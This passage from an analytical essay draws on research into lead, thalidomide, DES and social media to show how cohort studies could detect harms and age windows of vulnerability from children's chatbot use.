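Ernhart had also complained that nobody would show her the Rochester children's test results from age six. *Blood Lead Concentrations < 10 μg/dL and Child Intelligence* (Jusko, Henderson and colleagues, 2007) reported them the next year. Children whose lifetime average blood lead was between 5 and 9.9 μg/dL scored 4.9 points lower than those below 5. The analysis used a home-environment score from age six, which met one of her objections, but its data came from the same city, so it could not show that the result held elsewhere.

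In 2013 Crump and colleagues reanalysed the pooled data with different rules for handling the covariates. They found small errors and questioned some choices, but their results mostly supported the original paper, including an association in children whose blood lead had never exceeded 7 μg/dL. They thought a straight line described the data below 10 μg/dL well enough.

In a 2019 *Erratum*, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues traced the errors to the Boston cohort, where they had used the wrong part of the IQ test and recorded early blood lead 2 μg/dL too high. The corrections barely changed the overall estimates, but one detail changed in Ernhart's favour. By the rule the team had set in advance, blood lead in early childhood now fitted the data very slightly better than blood lead at the time of the test. They kept the measure from the time of the test because its estimate was more precise.

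The most recent challenge, Van Landingham, Fuller and Schoof (2020), *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ*, came from consultants at the firm Ramboll. They argue that below 5 μg/dL the influence of the mother's IQ, her education and the home may exceed or obscure the effect of lead. They added terms that let the effect of lead vary with these traits, which is useful but separate from controlling for confounding. Earlier analyses had already done that by including the traits. At 10 μg/dL their logarithmic model still gave a loss of 8.2 IQ points, and their straight-line model gave 2.0. The gap between these estimates fairly reflects the remaining uncertainty. Few scientists now doubt that lead lowers IQ, but the estimated loss in children with very little lead depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to sparse data.

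### Why the official level kept falling

The United States repeatedly lowered the blood lead level it counted as excessive. The last column of the table uses the 2005 formula to estimate how many IQ points a child at each level has lost, compared with a similar child at 2.4 μg/dL. The estimates in the top two rows are less reliable because blood lead levels of 40 or 60 μg/dL were rare in the pooled data.

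| Period | Official level (μg/dL) | IQ points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 60 | 8.7 |
| From 1971 | 40 | 7.6 |
| From 1978 | 30 | 6.8 |
| From 1985 | 25 | 6.3 |
| From 1991 | 10 | 3.9 |
| From 2012 | 5 | 2.0 |
| From 2021 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

A level of 60 often caused colic, anaemia or worse, so it marked the point where a doctor could see the illness. Each later level until 1991 marked roughly the lowest dose at which studies had shown harm, which parents and officials could easily mistake for the highest safe dose.

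In the late 1970s the typical American child under six had a blood lead level of about 15 μg/dL, so studies had hardly any children with low levels for comparison, which limited what they could show. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975) studied children near a smelter, comparing a group averaging 48 μg/dL with a control group averaging 27. The high-lead children did worse on the non-verbal part of the IQ test, but the two groups did not differ in full IQ. By the 2005 formula, the gap between them should have been only 1.6 points, and the controls had already lost 6.5 points compared with a child at 2.4 μg/dL. The study included no children with levels that low.

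As lead came out of petrol, paint and food cans, children's average blood lead fell to about 2 μg/dL by 1999. Researchers could then compare children at 5 or 8 μg/dL with less exposed children, and they found IQ losses at those levels too. With chatbots, the comparison group of children with little exposure is shrinking.

Regulators were sometimes slow to act on the studies. Jusko and colleagues note that in 2005 a working group advising the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, concluded that the weight of evidence linked blood lead levels below 10 to lower ability. The CDC still kept its level of concern at 10, and the group had warned that few directly relevant studies existed. In 2012 the CDC replaced the level of concern with a *reference value*, which marks the 2.5% of young children with the most lead in their blood and is not a safety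 threshold. The reference value falls as children's blood lead levels fall, and it has since dropped to 3.5.

*An international pooled analysis for obtaining a benchmark dose* (2013) estimated the dose of lead that lowers IQ by one point. Its conservative estimates were between about 0.1 and 1.0 μg/dL, below the blood lead level of most children alive today. A child at the current reference value may therefore still have lost some IQ, although at such low doses this conclusion again depends on the assumed shape of the dose-response curve.

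### Treating children after the exposure

If lead's damage is reversible, a country could wait until it is sure of the harm and then treat the affected children. The best test of that idea is the Treatment of Lead-Exposed Children trial, which ran in four American cities in the 1990s. It enrolled 780 children aged about one to two and a half, with blood lead between 20 and 44 μg/dL, and randomly assigned them to receive either a placebo or succimer, a drug that binds lead so that the body can excrete it, a treatment called chelation.

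The drug reduced blood lead, which averaged 4.5 μg/dL lower in the treated children than in the others over the first six months. Three years after treatment began, the treated children scored about one point lower on IQ tests, a difference well within chance. A follow-up at age seven also found no benefit.

Lead may well have already done harm that removing it could not undo, but the trial is weaker evidence for this than people often suppose. By the 2005 formula, cutting blood lead from 25 to 20.5 μg/dL would raise IQ by only about half a point, while a trial with 390 children per group can reliably detect a gain of about three points. So the trial shows that this treatment does not restore a large loss. It does not show whether a child whose blood lead fell from 25 to 5 μg/dL and stayed there would recover.

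That is still discouraging for anyone deciding whether to wait for proof. Doctors gave toddlers a drug that lowered their exposure and found no measurable benefit.

### Into adulthood

The losses also seem to last. Mazumdar, Bellinger and colleagues (2011), in *Low-level environmental lead exposure in childhood and adult intellectual function*, found that among 43 adults from the Boston cohort, those with more lead in childhood still had lower scores. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Needleman also followed up the children from his tooth study. According to the Juvenile Council's *Herbert L. Needleman, M.D*, he showed that those with more lead were more likely to leave high school without a diploma and to have reading disabilities.

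Better evidence comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed about a thousand people born in 1972 and 1973. Therapy Toronto's *Consequences of lead exposure in childhood*, a copy of a university press release, describes results for more than 500 of them. By age 38, those exposed to more lead as children had lost slightly more IQ and occupational standing. The lead came mainly from petrol and reached rich and poor children in Dunedin alike, so family income is unlikely to explain the difference.

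The loss per person was slight, but it added up to a large total because so many people were exposed. Rothenberg and Rothenberg (2005), in *Testing the Dose–Response Specification in Epidemiology*, estimated what the United States gained when its average blood lead fell from 17.1 μg/dL in 1976 to 2.0 in 1999. The 2005 logarithmic formula gives a gain of 5.8 IQ points per child. They valued lifetime earnings at $723,000 and each IQ point at 2% of that, then multiplied by the 3.8 million children born in a year. The estimated benefit was $319 billion for each year's births. A straight line in place of the logarithm gave $149 billion, so more than half of the estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

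McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) used records of petrol consumption and blood surveys to estimate the lead exposure of Americans born since 1940. They put the total loss from all sources of lead among people alive in 2015 at about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. They calculated this loss, rather than measuring it, by multiplying reconstructed blood lead levels by the slopes relating blood lead to IQ in the cohort studies. Any confounding that remains in those studies therefore carries over into the total.

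### What lead had that AI lacks

Much of this work would be hard to repeat for chatbots. A laboratory can measure lead in a drop of blood, and 10 μg/dL means the same in Rochester as in Port Pirie. An hour with a chatbot might be spent on algebra or on talking about a quarrel with a friend, and no test can measure that exposure afterwards. Lead also stayed the same substance, so researchers could pool data on children born decades apart, whereas chatbots change every few months.

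Researchers studying lead could also run experiments on animals. The 2005 paper had only observational data on children, so its argument that lead was the cause relied partly on experiments in rodents and monkeys, where scientists control the dose and differences in income or schooling can't confound the results. Researchers studying AI exposure can't do the same, because no animal can stand in for a twelve-year-old asking an AI for advice.

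Biologists also knew some of what lead does inside the body. McMichael et al. list disturbed enzymes, impaired production of haem (the part of the blood that carries oxygen) and altered electrical responses in the brain, with some of these effects occurring at blood lead levels below 15 μg/dL. This helped make a small effect on IQ believable, even though Lanphear and colleagues acknowledged that they could not attribute the loss they measured to any one mechanism. For AI there are only proposed psychological mechanisms, such as lost practice in handling quarrels, and some of those proposed would be beneficial.

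Finally, a child has no use for lead, which *Association of umbilical cord blood lead with neonatal behavior* calls "physiologically redundant". If the critics had been right that the effect below 10 μg/dL was due to confounding, governments would have wasted money on cleaning up, but no child would have been worse off for having less lead. A mistaken restriction on chatbots could take a tutor or a confidant away from a child who had no other. Because a chatbot might help children, researchers can also test one in a randomised trial, whereas nobody could ethically give children lead to see what happened.

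## Ages of greater vulnerability and how to detect them

Lead seems to harm children at any age, but thalidomide did its damage only when taken on particular days of pregnancy. Women in more than 40 countries took this sedative for nausea and sleeplessness in the late 1950s, and more than 10,000 of their children were born with severe deformities. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz and others asked the mothers when they had taken it, and found that the damage came from tablets taken between about the 20th and the 36th day after conception. The drug deformed the ears if taken early in that period, the arms if taken later, and the legs if taken a few days after that. A woman who took it only in the fifth month generally had a child with normal limbs.

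An age range like this, outside which the exposure has no such effect, is a *critical window*. In a *sensitive period*, an exposure has a stronger effect than at other ages, but still has some effect at them. *A life course approach to reproductive health* uses the same distinction and suggests that critical windows are easier to see in the development of biological systems, while sensitive periods are probably more common in behaviour. If so, the effects of chatbot exposure are more likely to have a sensitive period than a window as sharp as thalidomide's.

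Some researchers distinguish critical periods from sensitive ones by whether the damage can be undone. *Life course socioeconomic position and cognitive aging in later life* defines harm from a critical period as irreversible and harm from a sensitive period as partly repairable by later experience. The best experiment on repair is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which in the early 2000s enrolled 136 children aged 6 to 31 months living in Romanian institutions. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families that the project recruited and paid. At three and a half, the foster children averaged about 86 on a test of mental development, the other half averaged 77, and children raised by their own families averaged 103.

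The foster children who moved earliest did best. Those who moved before 18 months averaged about 94, those who moved between 18 and 24 months averaged 89, and those who moved later averaged about 80, hardly better than the children who stayed. So the benefit of a family faded gradually over the second year of life, which fits a sensitive period.

But the lottery determined only which children got a foster family, not the age at which they got one. Most of the children had entered an institution soon after birth, so those who left earliest had also spent the least time there. The same scores could therefore come from a sensitive period before age two or from harm that builds up with every month of neglect. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare children who spent equally long in an institution but at different ages.

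### Estimating an effect for each age

Thalidomide's window was easy to find because the deformities were visible at birth and otherwise very rare. For a small loss that overlaps with ordinary differences between people, researchers have to estimate how much exposure at each age contributes. Suppose a team records the chatbot use of several thousand children every year from 8 to 17 and tests their social skill at 20. It can then fit the equation

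score at 20 = *c* + *β*₈*x*₈ + *β*₉*x*₉ + … + *β*₁₇*x*₁₇ + *e*,

where *x*₁₂ is a child's exposure at age 12, *c* is a constant and *e* is everything else that affects the score. Statisticians call this a *distributed-lag model*, because it spreads the effect over several earlier times. The coefficient *β*₁₂ is the difference in score between two children whose exposure differed by one unit at 12 and was the same at every other age. *Metabolism-disrupting compounds and metabolic health during the menopausal transition* recommends such models for research on midlife and notes that they are already common in studies of children's environmental health.

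A year of nightly confiding counts as one unit of exposure. If *β*₁₂ and *β*₁₃ are both −1 and the other coefficients are zero, ages 12 and 13 are a critical window. The girl who confided in a chatbot from 12 to 14 loses her two points, and a girl who did the same from 16 to 18 loses nothing. If all ten coefficients are −1, both girls lose two points, and only the total dose matters. If the coefficients are −1 at 12 and 13 and −0.3 elsewhere, ages 12 and 13 are a sensitive period. *The last two decades of life course epidemiology* treats both kinds of period as special cases of accumulation, in which the years count unequally.

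A team that already suspects a particular period can use a simpler equation. *A structured approach to hypotheses involving continuous exposures over the life course* represents accumulation with a child's average exposure, a critical period with exposure during that period alone, and a sensitive period with both. If exposure during the suspected period does not improve the fit once the average is in the equation, the data give no reason to single that period out.

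Many studies test one age at a time, which is misleading when the same children have high exposure year after year. Suppose that only exposure at age 2 matters, that each standard deviation of it lowers a child's score by 3 points, and that exposures at 2 and 6 correlate at 0.8. Children whose exposure at 6 is one standard deviation above average were, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above average at 2, so they score 2.4 points lower than children with average exposure at 6. A study that measured exposure only at 6 would wrongly attribute those 2.4 points to exposure at that age.

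With both ages in the equation, a large enough sample gives the right answer, 3 points and zero. But the estimates depend only on the variation in exposure at one age that exposure at the other doesn't predict. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variation, so the team needs 2.8 times as many children for the same precision. It must also measure exposure equally well at both ages. If its record is poor at 2 and good at 6, the estimate for age 6 will include some of the effect of exposure at 2.

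When one equation estimates a separate effect for each of ten ages, the estimates can vary widely, for instance from +5 at age 11 to −6 at age 12. Analysts usually stabilise them by assuming that the effect changes smoothly with age. This is reasonable for most kinds of development, but it would spread the effect of a one-year window over the neighbouring years.

### Why the worst age for lead is still disputed

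Research on lead shows how hard it can be to identify the most vulnerable age, even with good measurements. Blood lead typically peaks at about age two. In the Boston cohort, IQ at age ten was much more strongly related to blood lead at two than at any other age, which helped persuade experts that two was an especially vulnerable age. But in the pooled analysis, blood lead at the time of the IQ test was the better predictor. After a 2019 correction to that analysis, early childhood blood lead was very slightly better.

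Mazumdar and colleagues added a third answer when they tested 43 members of the Boston cohort at about 29. They compared eleven measures of childhood lead, one at a time, and the average of lead levels at ages 4 and 10 had the strongest link with adult IQ. They suggested that children may be more susceptible to lead at school age.

Their figures give little basis for ranking the ages by vulnerability. Each extra μg/dL of blood lead at age 10 went with a loss of 1.95 IQ points, compared with 0.90 at six months, but blood lead varied about twice as much among the babies as among the ten-year-olds. Per standard deviation of lead, the loss was 5.3 points at age 10, 4.5 at age 4 and 4.8 at six months, and a sample of 43 is too small to distinguish these. The researchers also tested whether the ratio of later to earlier lead made a difference, and found no significant effect. They acknowledge that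 blood lead may simply be steadier at school age, and so a better measure of what a child has absorbed.

The pooled analysis had 1,333 children, but its four measures of lead correlated with one another at between 0.74 and 0.96. Some correlation was inevitable, since a child's lifetime average includes the early years. When two measures correlate at 0.96, only about 8% of the variation in each is independent of the other, so a sample of 1,333 children gives about as much information about the difference between their effects as 100 children would if the measures were uncorrelated.

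The dispute mattered little in practice for lead, because governments wanted to protect children of every age from it. A similar dispute about chatbots would matter more, because an age limit protects children only if it covers the ages at which the harm occurs.

### What it costs to look for a window

Suppose chatbots lower mood by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that effect with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level takes about 1,570 children per group. A team wants to know whether the effect is larger at ages 11 to 13 than at 14 to 16, and the true effects are 0.125 and 0.075. The difference between them, 0.05, is half the average effect.

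Each age band contains only half the children, so the typical error in its estimate is √2 times as large as the error in the average effect. Subtracting one band's estimate from the other combines their errors, so the error in the gap is twice the error in the average effect. The gap is also half as large as the average effect, which makes it only a quarter as large relative to its error. Since error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the team needs 16 times as many children, or about 25,000 per group, to detect the gap as reliably.

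A sharper window is much easier to detect. If the effect is 0.2 in the younger band and zero in the older one, the average is still 0.1, but the gap between the bands is 0.2. That is twice the average effect, which exactly offsets the doubled standard error, so the original 1,570 per group are enough. A study that finds no difference between ages may therefore rule out a critical window without ruling out a mild sensitive period.

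Ignoring age altogether is the worst approach, because the unaffected ages dilute the average. An effect of 0.2 confined to one year out of ten averages 0.02 across all ten, which takes 39,200 children per group to detect, compared with about 390 if only the affected year is tested. A team that doesn't know which year is affected can test all ten separately, using a stricter significance threshold to allow for ten chances of a false alarm. That takes about 670 children per group at each age, or 6,700 per group in all, about a sixth of the number needed to detect the averaged effect.

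### The windows for social media

The best-known study to look for such ages in digital technology use is *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022). It used a British survey that revisits the same households every year. The main analysis covered 17,409 people aged 10 to 21, who took part up to seven times between 2011 and 2018. They reported how many hours they spent "chatting or interacting with friends" through social media on a normal school day or weekday, choosing from five answers that ranged from none to seven or more hours. They also rated their satisfaction with life on a seven-point scale.

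Their method, a *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, compares each person with themselves. It estimates a person's usual social media use and life satisfaction, allowing for age. It then tests whether a year of unusually high use is followed, a year later, by unusually low satisfaction, after allowing for the tendency of one bad year to follow another. Stable differences between people, such as temperament or a long-standing lack of friends, should therefore not distort the result. The model also includes the reverse path, from satisfaction to later use. The only other characteristics it includes are household income and neighbourhood poverty.

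The team estimated the path from social media use to satisfaction separately for each age and sex, which gave 22 coefficients in standard deviations. A negative coefficient means that more use than usual preceded lower satisfaction than usual.

| Age when use was measured | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 (*p* = 0.753) | −0.04 (*p* = 0.291) |
| 11 | −0.09 (*p* = 0.020) | −0.04 (*p* = 0.275) |
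| 12 | −0.12 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.01 (*p* = 0.708) |
| 13 | −0.07 (*p* = 0.019) | −0.04 (*p* = 0.202) |
| 14 | −0.04 (*p* = 0.215) | −0.10 (*p* = 0.005) |
| 15 | 0.01 (*p* = 0.784) | −0.12 (*p* = 0.001) |
| 16 | −0.06 (*p* = 0.080) | 0.02 (*p* = 0.551) |
| 17 | 0.00 (*p* = 0.937) | 0.01 (*p* = 0.806) |
| 18 | 0.02 (*p* = 0.642) | 0.00 (*p* = 0.956) |
| 19 | −0.13 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.13 (*p* = 0.001) |
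| 20 | −0.05 (*p* = 0.181) | 0.02 (*p* = 0.614) |

The *p* value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if there were no effect. Seven of the 22 *p* values are below 0.05, at ages 11 to 13 and 19 for girls and 14, 15 and 19 for boys. The paper calls these ages windows of sensitivity. The effects are small. At 12, the early age with the largest effect for girls, moving up one step on the scale of hours preceded a drop of 0.14 on the seven-point satisfaction scale. Lower satisfaction also preceded slightly more social media use, by about the same amount at every age.

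With 22 tests, about one *p* value would fall below 0.05 by chance, so seven is far too many to be all chance. Four coefficients (girls at 12 and 19, and boys at 15 and 19) also pass a strict correction, which requires each *p* value to be below 0.05/22, or 0.0023. The team also found that a model that forced the effect to be the same for every age and both sexes fitted the data clearly worse than one that let it vary.

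The effect varied with age and sex, but the windows' exact start and end ages are uncertain. The estimate for girls at 13 falls within a window and the one at 14 does not, yet the two differ by less than their margins of error. The boys' window ends abruptly after 15, but the survey question also changed at that point. Children up to 15 rated their happiness by choosing among smiley faces, while those 16 and over rated their satisfaction in words, so the boys' figure for 15 compares answers to two different questions. The change probably didn't create the result, because the team found no shift in average scores between the questionnaires and girls show no effect at that age.

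The paper sets out the assumptions needed to interpret these numbers as causal effects. The most doubtful is that nothing else changed in a person's life that affected both social media use and satisfaction. If classmates start bullying a girl at 12, she may spend more time online that year and be unhappier at 13, and the model would count her unhappiness as an effect of the time online. Another assumption is that a year is the right interval for measuring effects. The model would miss a harm that passes within weeks.

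### Puberty or school

Orben and colleagues suggest that the earlier windows might reflect puberty, which starts sooner in girls, and that the one at 19 might reflect leaving home. They acknowledge that both ideas are guesses, since the survey measured neither puberty nor friendships. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on social media use and wellbeing over adolescence*, the psychiatrist Bernadka Dubicka said that the study couldn't explain why the windows exist, and that its data stop in 2018, before social media became even more prominent in young people's lives.

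Many things besides puberty change with age. Most English children move to a large secondary school at 11, sit national exams at about 16 and leave school at 18. A girl who uses social media more at 11 may be struggling with a new school. But boys change schools at the same age, so the move could explain why girls showed an effect at 12 and boys didn't until 14 only if it affected girls differently. The window at 19 is the same for both sexes, as one would expect of a shared change in circumstances.

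Better data could separate these explanations. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, a study of German adolescents, recorded age but not stage of puberty, and notes this as a weakness because children of the same age differ widely in how far through puberty they are. If researchers recorded both, they could compare 12-year-olds in the same school year who are at different stages of puberty. They could also compare countries where children change schools at different ages.

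Whether a harm is tied to changing school or to puberty would affect what anyone could do about it. Children could be helped with the first during the year they change school, but the second would start at a different age for each child. In *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures*, Livingstone and Sylwander (2025) observe that the results seem to imply different age limits for girls and boys, which would be hard to turn into policy.

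### Attempts to find the same windows

Three later cohort studies are relevant to the early windows, and they agree only in part. The closest test is *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026), which followed 1,195 children in Melbourne. It compared children who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one, and measured their mental health a year later. The differences were largest at 12 and 13. Girls of that age had 10.8 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 heavy users, and boys had 7.2 more. Where heavy use was also associated with higher risk at later ages, the differences were about half as large.

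This fits the window that Orben and colleagues found for girls, but not the one for boys, who were at greatest risk two years before theirs. The age pattern is also uncertain. The margin of error for the younger girls runs from 2.7 to 18.9 per 100, which easily includes the 6.7 for girls of all ages. Using social media for more than two hours a day was also rare at 12 but normal at 17, when about half of the girls reported it. Twelve-year-olds who use it that much may be unusual in other ways, such as having less supervision, so confounding may differ between the two ages. The team adjusted for earlier symptoms, parental support, bullying and sleep, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

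*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of model as Orben and colleagues to 11,876 children in the United States, starting at age 9 or 10. Using social media more than usual in the first year had no significant link with depressive symptoms a year later (0.03), but the estimates for the next two years were 0.07 and 0.09. The increase might mean that a window of vulnerability opens at about 11. It might also reflect low exposure at the start, since the children averaged only about seven minutes of social media a day in the first year. The margin of error for that year's estimate also includes 0.07.

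The contrary evidence comes from a Norwegian study, *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Steinsbekk, Nesi and Wichstrøm, 2023), which followed 810 children from age 10 to 16 and found no link between changes in use and later symptoms at any age, in either sex. Its measure of symptoms was the best of the four studies, because trained interviewers questioned both the child and a parent. But it measured use by how often children posted, liked and commented, which leaves out silent scrolling, and the interviews were two years apart. With only about 400 children of each sex, it had roughly an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 within either sex, so it could easily have missed effects as small as the British ones.

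A wider review, *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, found that the link between social media and depression was stronger in early adolescence, but Vijayakumar and colleagues cite several long-running studies that found no differences by age. On balance, extra sensitivity at around 11 to 13 is fairly well supported for girls. The boys' window at 14 and 15 has no such support, and the window at 19 is untested in these cohorts because none of them measured use at that age.

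### Which windows are plausible for chatbots

Three periods of greater vulnerability seem likely enough to be worth studying: the first years of language, the preschool years when children learn whom to believe, and the years around puberty when friendships change.

The case for a separate sensitive period is strongest for language. The psychologist Elissa Newport tested deaf adults who had all used American Sign Language for decades, and those who first encountered it after age 12 had a weaker grasp of its grammar than those who had learned it from birth. Here the harm comes from a lack of early exposure. *Phenotypic Switching Resulting From Developmental Plasticity* notes that embryologists usually use "critical window" to mean a time when an exposure does damage, while language researchers often use it to mean a time when a child needs an exposure. An AI toy could therefore harm a two-year-old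 by replacing conversation with parents, even if nothing it said was wrong.

It is unclear whether a chatbot could also supply some of that conversation. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues reported that nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after sessions with a live speaker but not after recordings. Later experiments found that toddlers could learn new words over live video, where the person on the screen responded to them. A chatbot also responds, so the poor results for recordings may not apply to it.

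The evidence for a sensitive period is weaker for trust. By about age four, children prefer to learn a new word from a speaker who has named familiar objects correctly over one who has made mistakes. These experiments show when the ability appears, but they don't show that a fluent machine that is often wrong would do lasting damage at that age. To establish a sensitive period, a study would have to show that the same experience has a larger or longer-lasting effect at four than at eight.

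For friendships around puberty, we have evidence from several years of real exposure, though to social media rather than chatbots. Orben and colleagues expected adolescents to be sensitive to social media because they become more attuned to how their peers see them. A chatbot has no audience of classmates, so it might spare a 12-year-old girl the comparisons that make social media unpleasant. It might also harm her more than it would at 17, if 12 is when she most needs practice at making up after a quarrel. A sensitive period increases the effects of both good and bad experiences, so a helpful chatbot could do the most good at the same ages when one that replaces friends could do the most harm.

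In one respect, researchers could separate the effects of exposure at different ages more easily for chatbots than for lead, if chatbot use changes from year to year as much as social media use does. Among the American children, social media use in successive years correlated at between 0.37 and 0.56. At 0.56, separating the effects of two ages takes about one and a half times as many children as it would if exposures at those ages were uncorrelated, compared with 13 times at lead's highest correlation. However, some of the apparent change in social media use comes from errors in the children's estimates of their own use, and these errors make exposure at every age look less harmful than it is.

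Studies of chatbots face a difficulty that studies of lead didn't. If a team follows only children born in 2013, they all turn 13 in 2026, and a harmful change to a popular product that year would look like greater vulnerability at 13. The team could tell the two apart by also following children born in 2011 and 2015. A harm that appears at 13 in all three groups points to age, while one that appears in all three in 2026, at ages 15, 13 and 11, points to the product.

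## Harms that appear years after exposure

Thalidomide's damage was visible at birth, but the harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) did not appear until the children had grown up. From 1940 doctors gave this synthetic oestrogen to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Four trials in the early 1950s found no benefit, and doctors prescribed it less often but did not stop. Then, in the late 1960s, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston diagnosed clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina, in several patients aged 15 to 22. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, a university's account of the research, reports that the hospital had never before recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* quotes Arthur Herbst, the gynaecologist who led the study, as later saying that "none of us had heard of it in young people".

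Herbst and two colleagues compared eight patients with 32 women who did not have the cancer. For each patient they chose four women born at the same hospital within five days of her, and they asked all 40 mothers about their pregnancies. Sestili reports in *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* that the mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken DES, and none of the other 32 had. Herbst's team published the study in April 1971, and the US Food and Drug Administration soon told doctors not to prescribe DES in pregnancy. Doctors in Europe kept prescribing it to pregnant women until 1978.

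The latency was long and varied. Most daughters with this cancer were diagnosed between 14 and 22, but *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) cites a review of 420 cases that found a small second peak at 42. Herbst's team suggested that the drug altered cells in the fetus and that the change became apparent only later.

DES also made many daughters infertile, and that harm appeared late for a different reason. Most of it seems to have come from problems in the womb and fallopian tubes, which a woman would not discover until she tried to have a child. Harm from a chatbot could stay hidden in the same way. A child who reads a little worse at eight may manage well until exam texts get long, and the girl who confided in a chatbot at 12 may not notice her two-point loss in social skill until she has to deal with difficult colleagues.

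### Why eight cases were enough, and when they are not

If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, each patient would be no more likely than the other four women in her set to have a mother who took it. In seven of the eight sets, exactly one mother had taken DES. The chance that it would be the patient's mother all seven times is (1/5)⁷, or about one in 78,000.

Doctors gave DES to women whose pregnancies were already going badly, so those problems, rather than the drug, might have caused their daughters' cancer. But some of the 32 other mothers had also bled during pregnancy or miscarried before, and their daughters were healthy. Later studies confirmed the link with the drug.

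So few cases could show that the drug caused the cancer because unexposed young women almost never developed it. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, found four cases among 4,652 exposed women, where national rates predicted 0.1. Because exposure raised the risk about 40-fold, nearly every case in an exposed woman is due to it. Yet only about one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer, so a team that followed a few hundred of them would probably have seen no cases.

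DES did far more harm through common conditions than through the cancer. By age 45, 33.3% of exposed women had experienced infertility, compared with 15.5% of unexposed women. That is about 178 extra cases of infertility and one case of the cancer for every 1,000 exposed daughters. But infertility is common anyway, and doctors had no reason to ask infertile patients what their mothers took in pregnancy. If 3% of women had been exposed, only about one infertile woman in 16 would be a DES daughter, and a group of eight infertile patients would more likely than not include none.

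Depression and weak reading are common too, and chatbots add the opposite difficulty because most teenagers use them. Suppose 64% of teenagers use chatbots, and 17.5% of users are depressed compared with 15% of non-users. A group of eight depressed teenagers would then include 5.4 users on average, compared with 5.1 if chatbots had no effect. Detecting that difference would take about 2,000 depressed teenagers and 2,000 others. Even then, loneliness could produce the same gap if it makes teenagers more likely both to use chatbots and to become depressed.

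More than fifty years after the DES warning, researchers still don't know whether the drug causes depression in the daughters of women who took it. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* cites one study that found a 40% higher risk in daughters and others that found no increase. Researchers began studying the daughters because of a rare cancer and looked for common harms only afterward. If chatbots cause only common harms, researchers may never get such a clue.

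### How a long cohort study works

The figures for infertility come from cohorts that began in the 1970s. Researchers identified most of the women from medical records that showed whether their mothers had taken DES, examined many of them every year for five years, and sent questionnaires until 2001, when the women were 48 on average.

A trial in the early 1950s tested whether the drug DES helped pregnancies. In 1975, researchers used its records to look for the children and enrolled 83% of the exposed daughters and 77% of the unexposed ones. This let them study a harm that nobody had suspected during the trial. A company or university that runs a chatbot trial today could make a similar follow-up possible by keeping participants' contact details and asking permission to use them in ten years.

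A cohort study's great advantage is that it records what people were like before the exposure. For example, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed American children since they were 9 or 10. Teenagers who start using marijuana at 12 to 14 have more early symptoms of psychosis, but according to Psychiatric News' *10 Years of the ABCD Study* (2026), the symptoms began, on average, before they started using marijuana. A survey taken only at 15 might have suggested that the drug caused the symptoms.

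#### Dropout

People drop out of long studies, and how much this distorts the results depends on who leaves. Suppose a team follows 1,000 chatbot users and 1,000 non-users, and 175 of the users and 150 of the non-users are depressed at 20. If 20% of the depressed users drop out but only 5% of everyone else does, the team will find depression in 15.2% of the remaining users and 15.0% of the remaining non-users. Nearly all of the 2.5-point difference disappears, even though the team has kept 92% of the users.

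If depressed people in both groups leave at the same 20% rate, the measured depression rates are 15.2% and 12.9%. Both are too low, but most of the gap between them remains. A team should therefore compare dropout between the exposed and unexposed groups, and check how the people who left were doing when it last saw them. ABCD has kept a remarkable 95% of its 11,880 children, but the example shows that high overall retention does not rule out bias from dropout.

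#### Changing tests

A vocabulary test for five-year-olds is too easy for 16-year-olds, so a long study has to change its tests as the children grow. Its questions also change for other reasons. In the first two rounds of the ABCD Study, children chose their daily screen time from seven options that ended at "4+ hours". From the second-year follow-up, they gave hours and minutes. ABCD Study's *Novel Technologies* also shows that the team split one question about video games into two, merged separate questions about television and online video, and from the fifth year asked several questions only about weekends. If a child's recorded use jumps between two rounds, the child's habits may have changed, or only the question. A team can check by giving some children both versions in the same round.

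#### Age, calendar year and birth year

A child's age is the calendar year minus the birth year, so any two of these determine the third. Suppose surveys find that mood falls by one point with each year of age, whatever year children were born. Growing up may lower mood, or mood may fall by one point every calendar year for everybody while each new birth year starts one point higher. No amount of data can separate these explanations, because they predict the same score for every child in every year.

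Following children born in different years can reveal a sudden change, such as a harmful chatbot update, but it can't separate steady trends from one another. Chatbot use has grown fairly steadily, so researchers have to add an assumption from outside the data, for instance that children born two years apart start out much alike.

ABCD recruited all its participants at age 9 or 10, between 2016 and 2018, so they were born within a few years of each other. Nearly all of them were between about 10 and 14 when the pandemic began, which makes it hard to separate the pandemic's effect from that of early adolescence.

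### The cohorts that could ask about AI

Three large studies already have funding, staff and participating families. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study is the oldest. The HEALthy Brain and Child Development (HBCD) Study is its American successor for younger children, and Generation New Era is the first UK-wide birth cohort in 25 years.

| Study | Size | Ages followed | Period of AI exposure it could cover | Data |
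|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 11,880 children | 9–10 to about 19–20 | From about age 13 | Released yearly; tenth-year data probably around 2029 |
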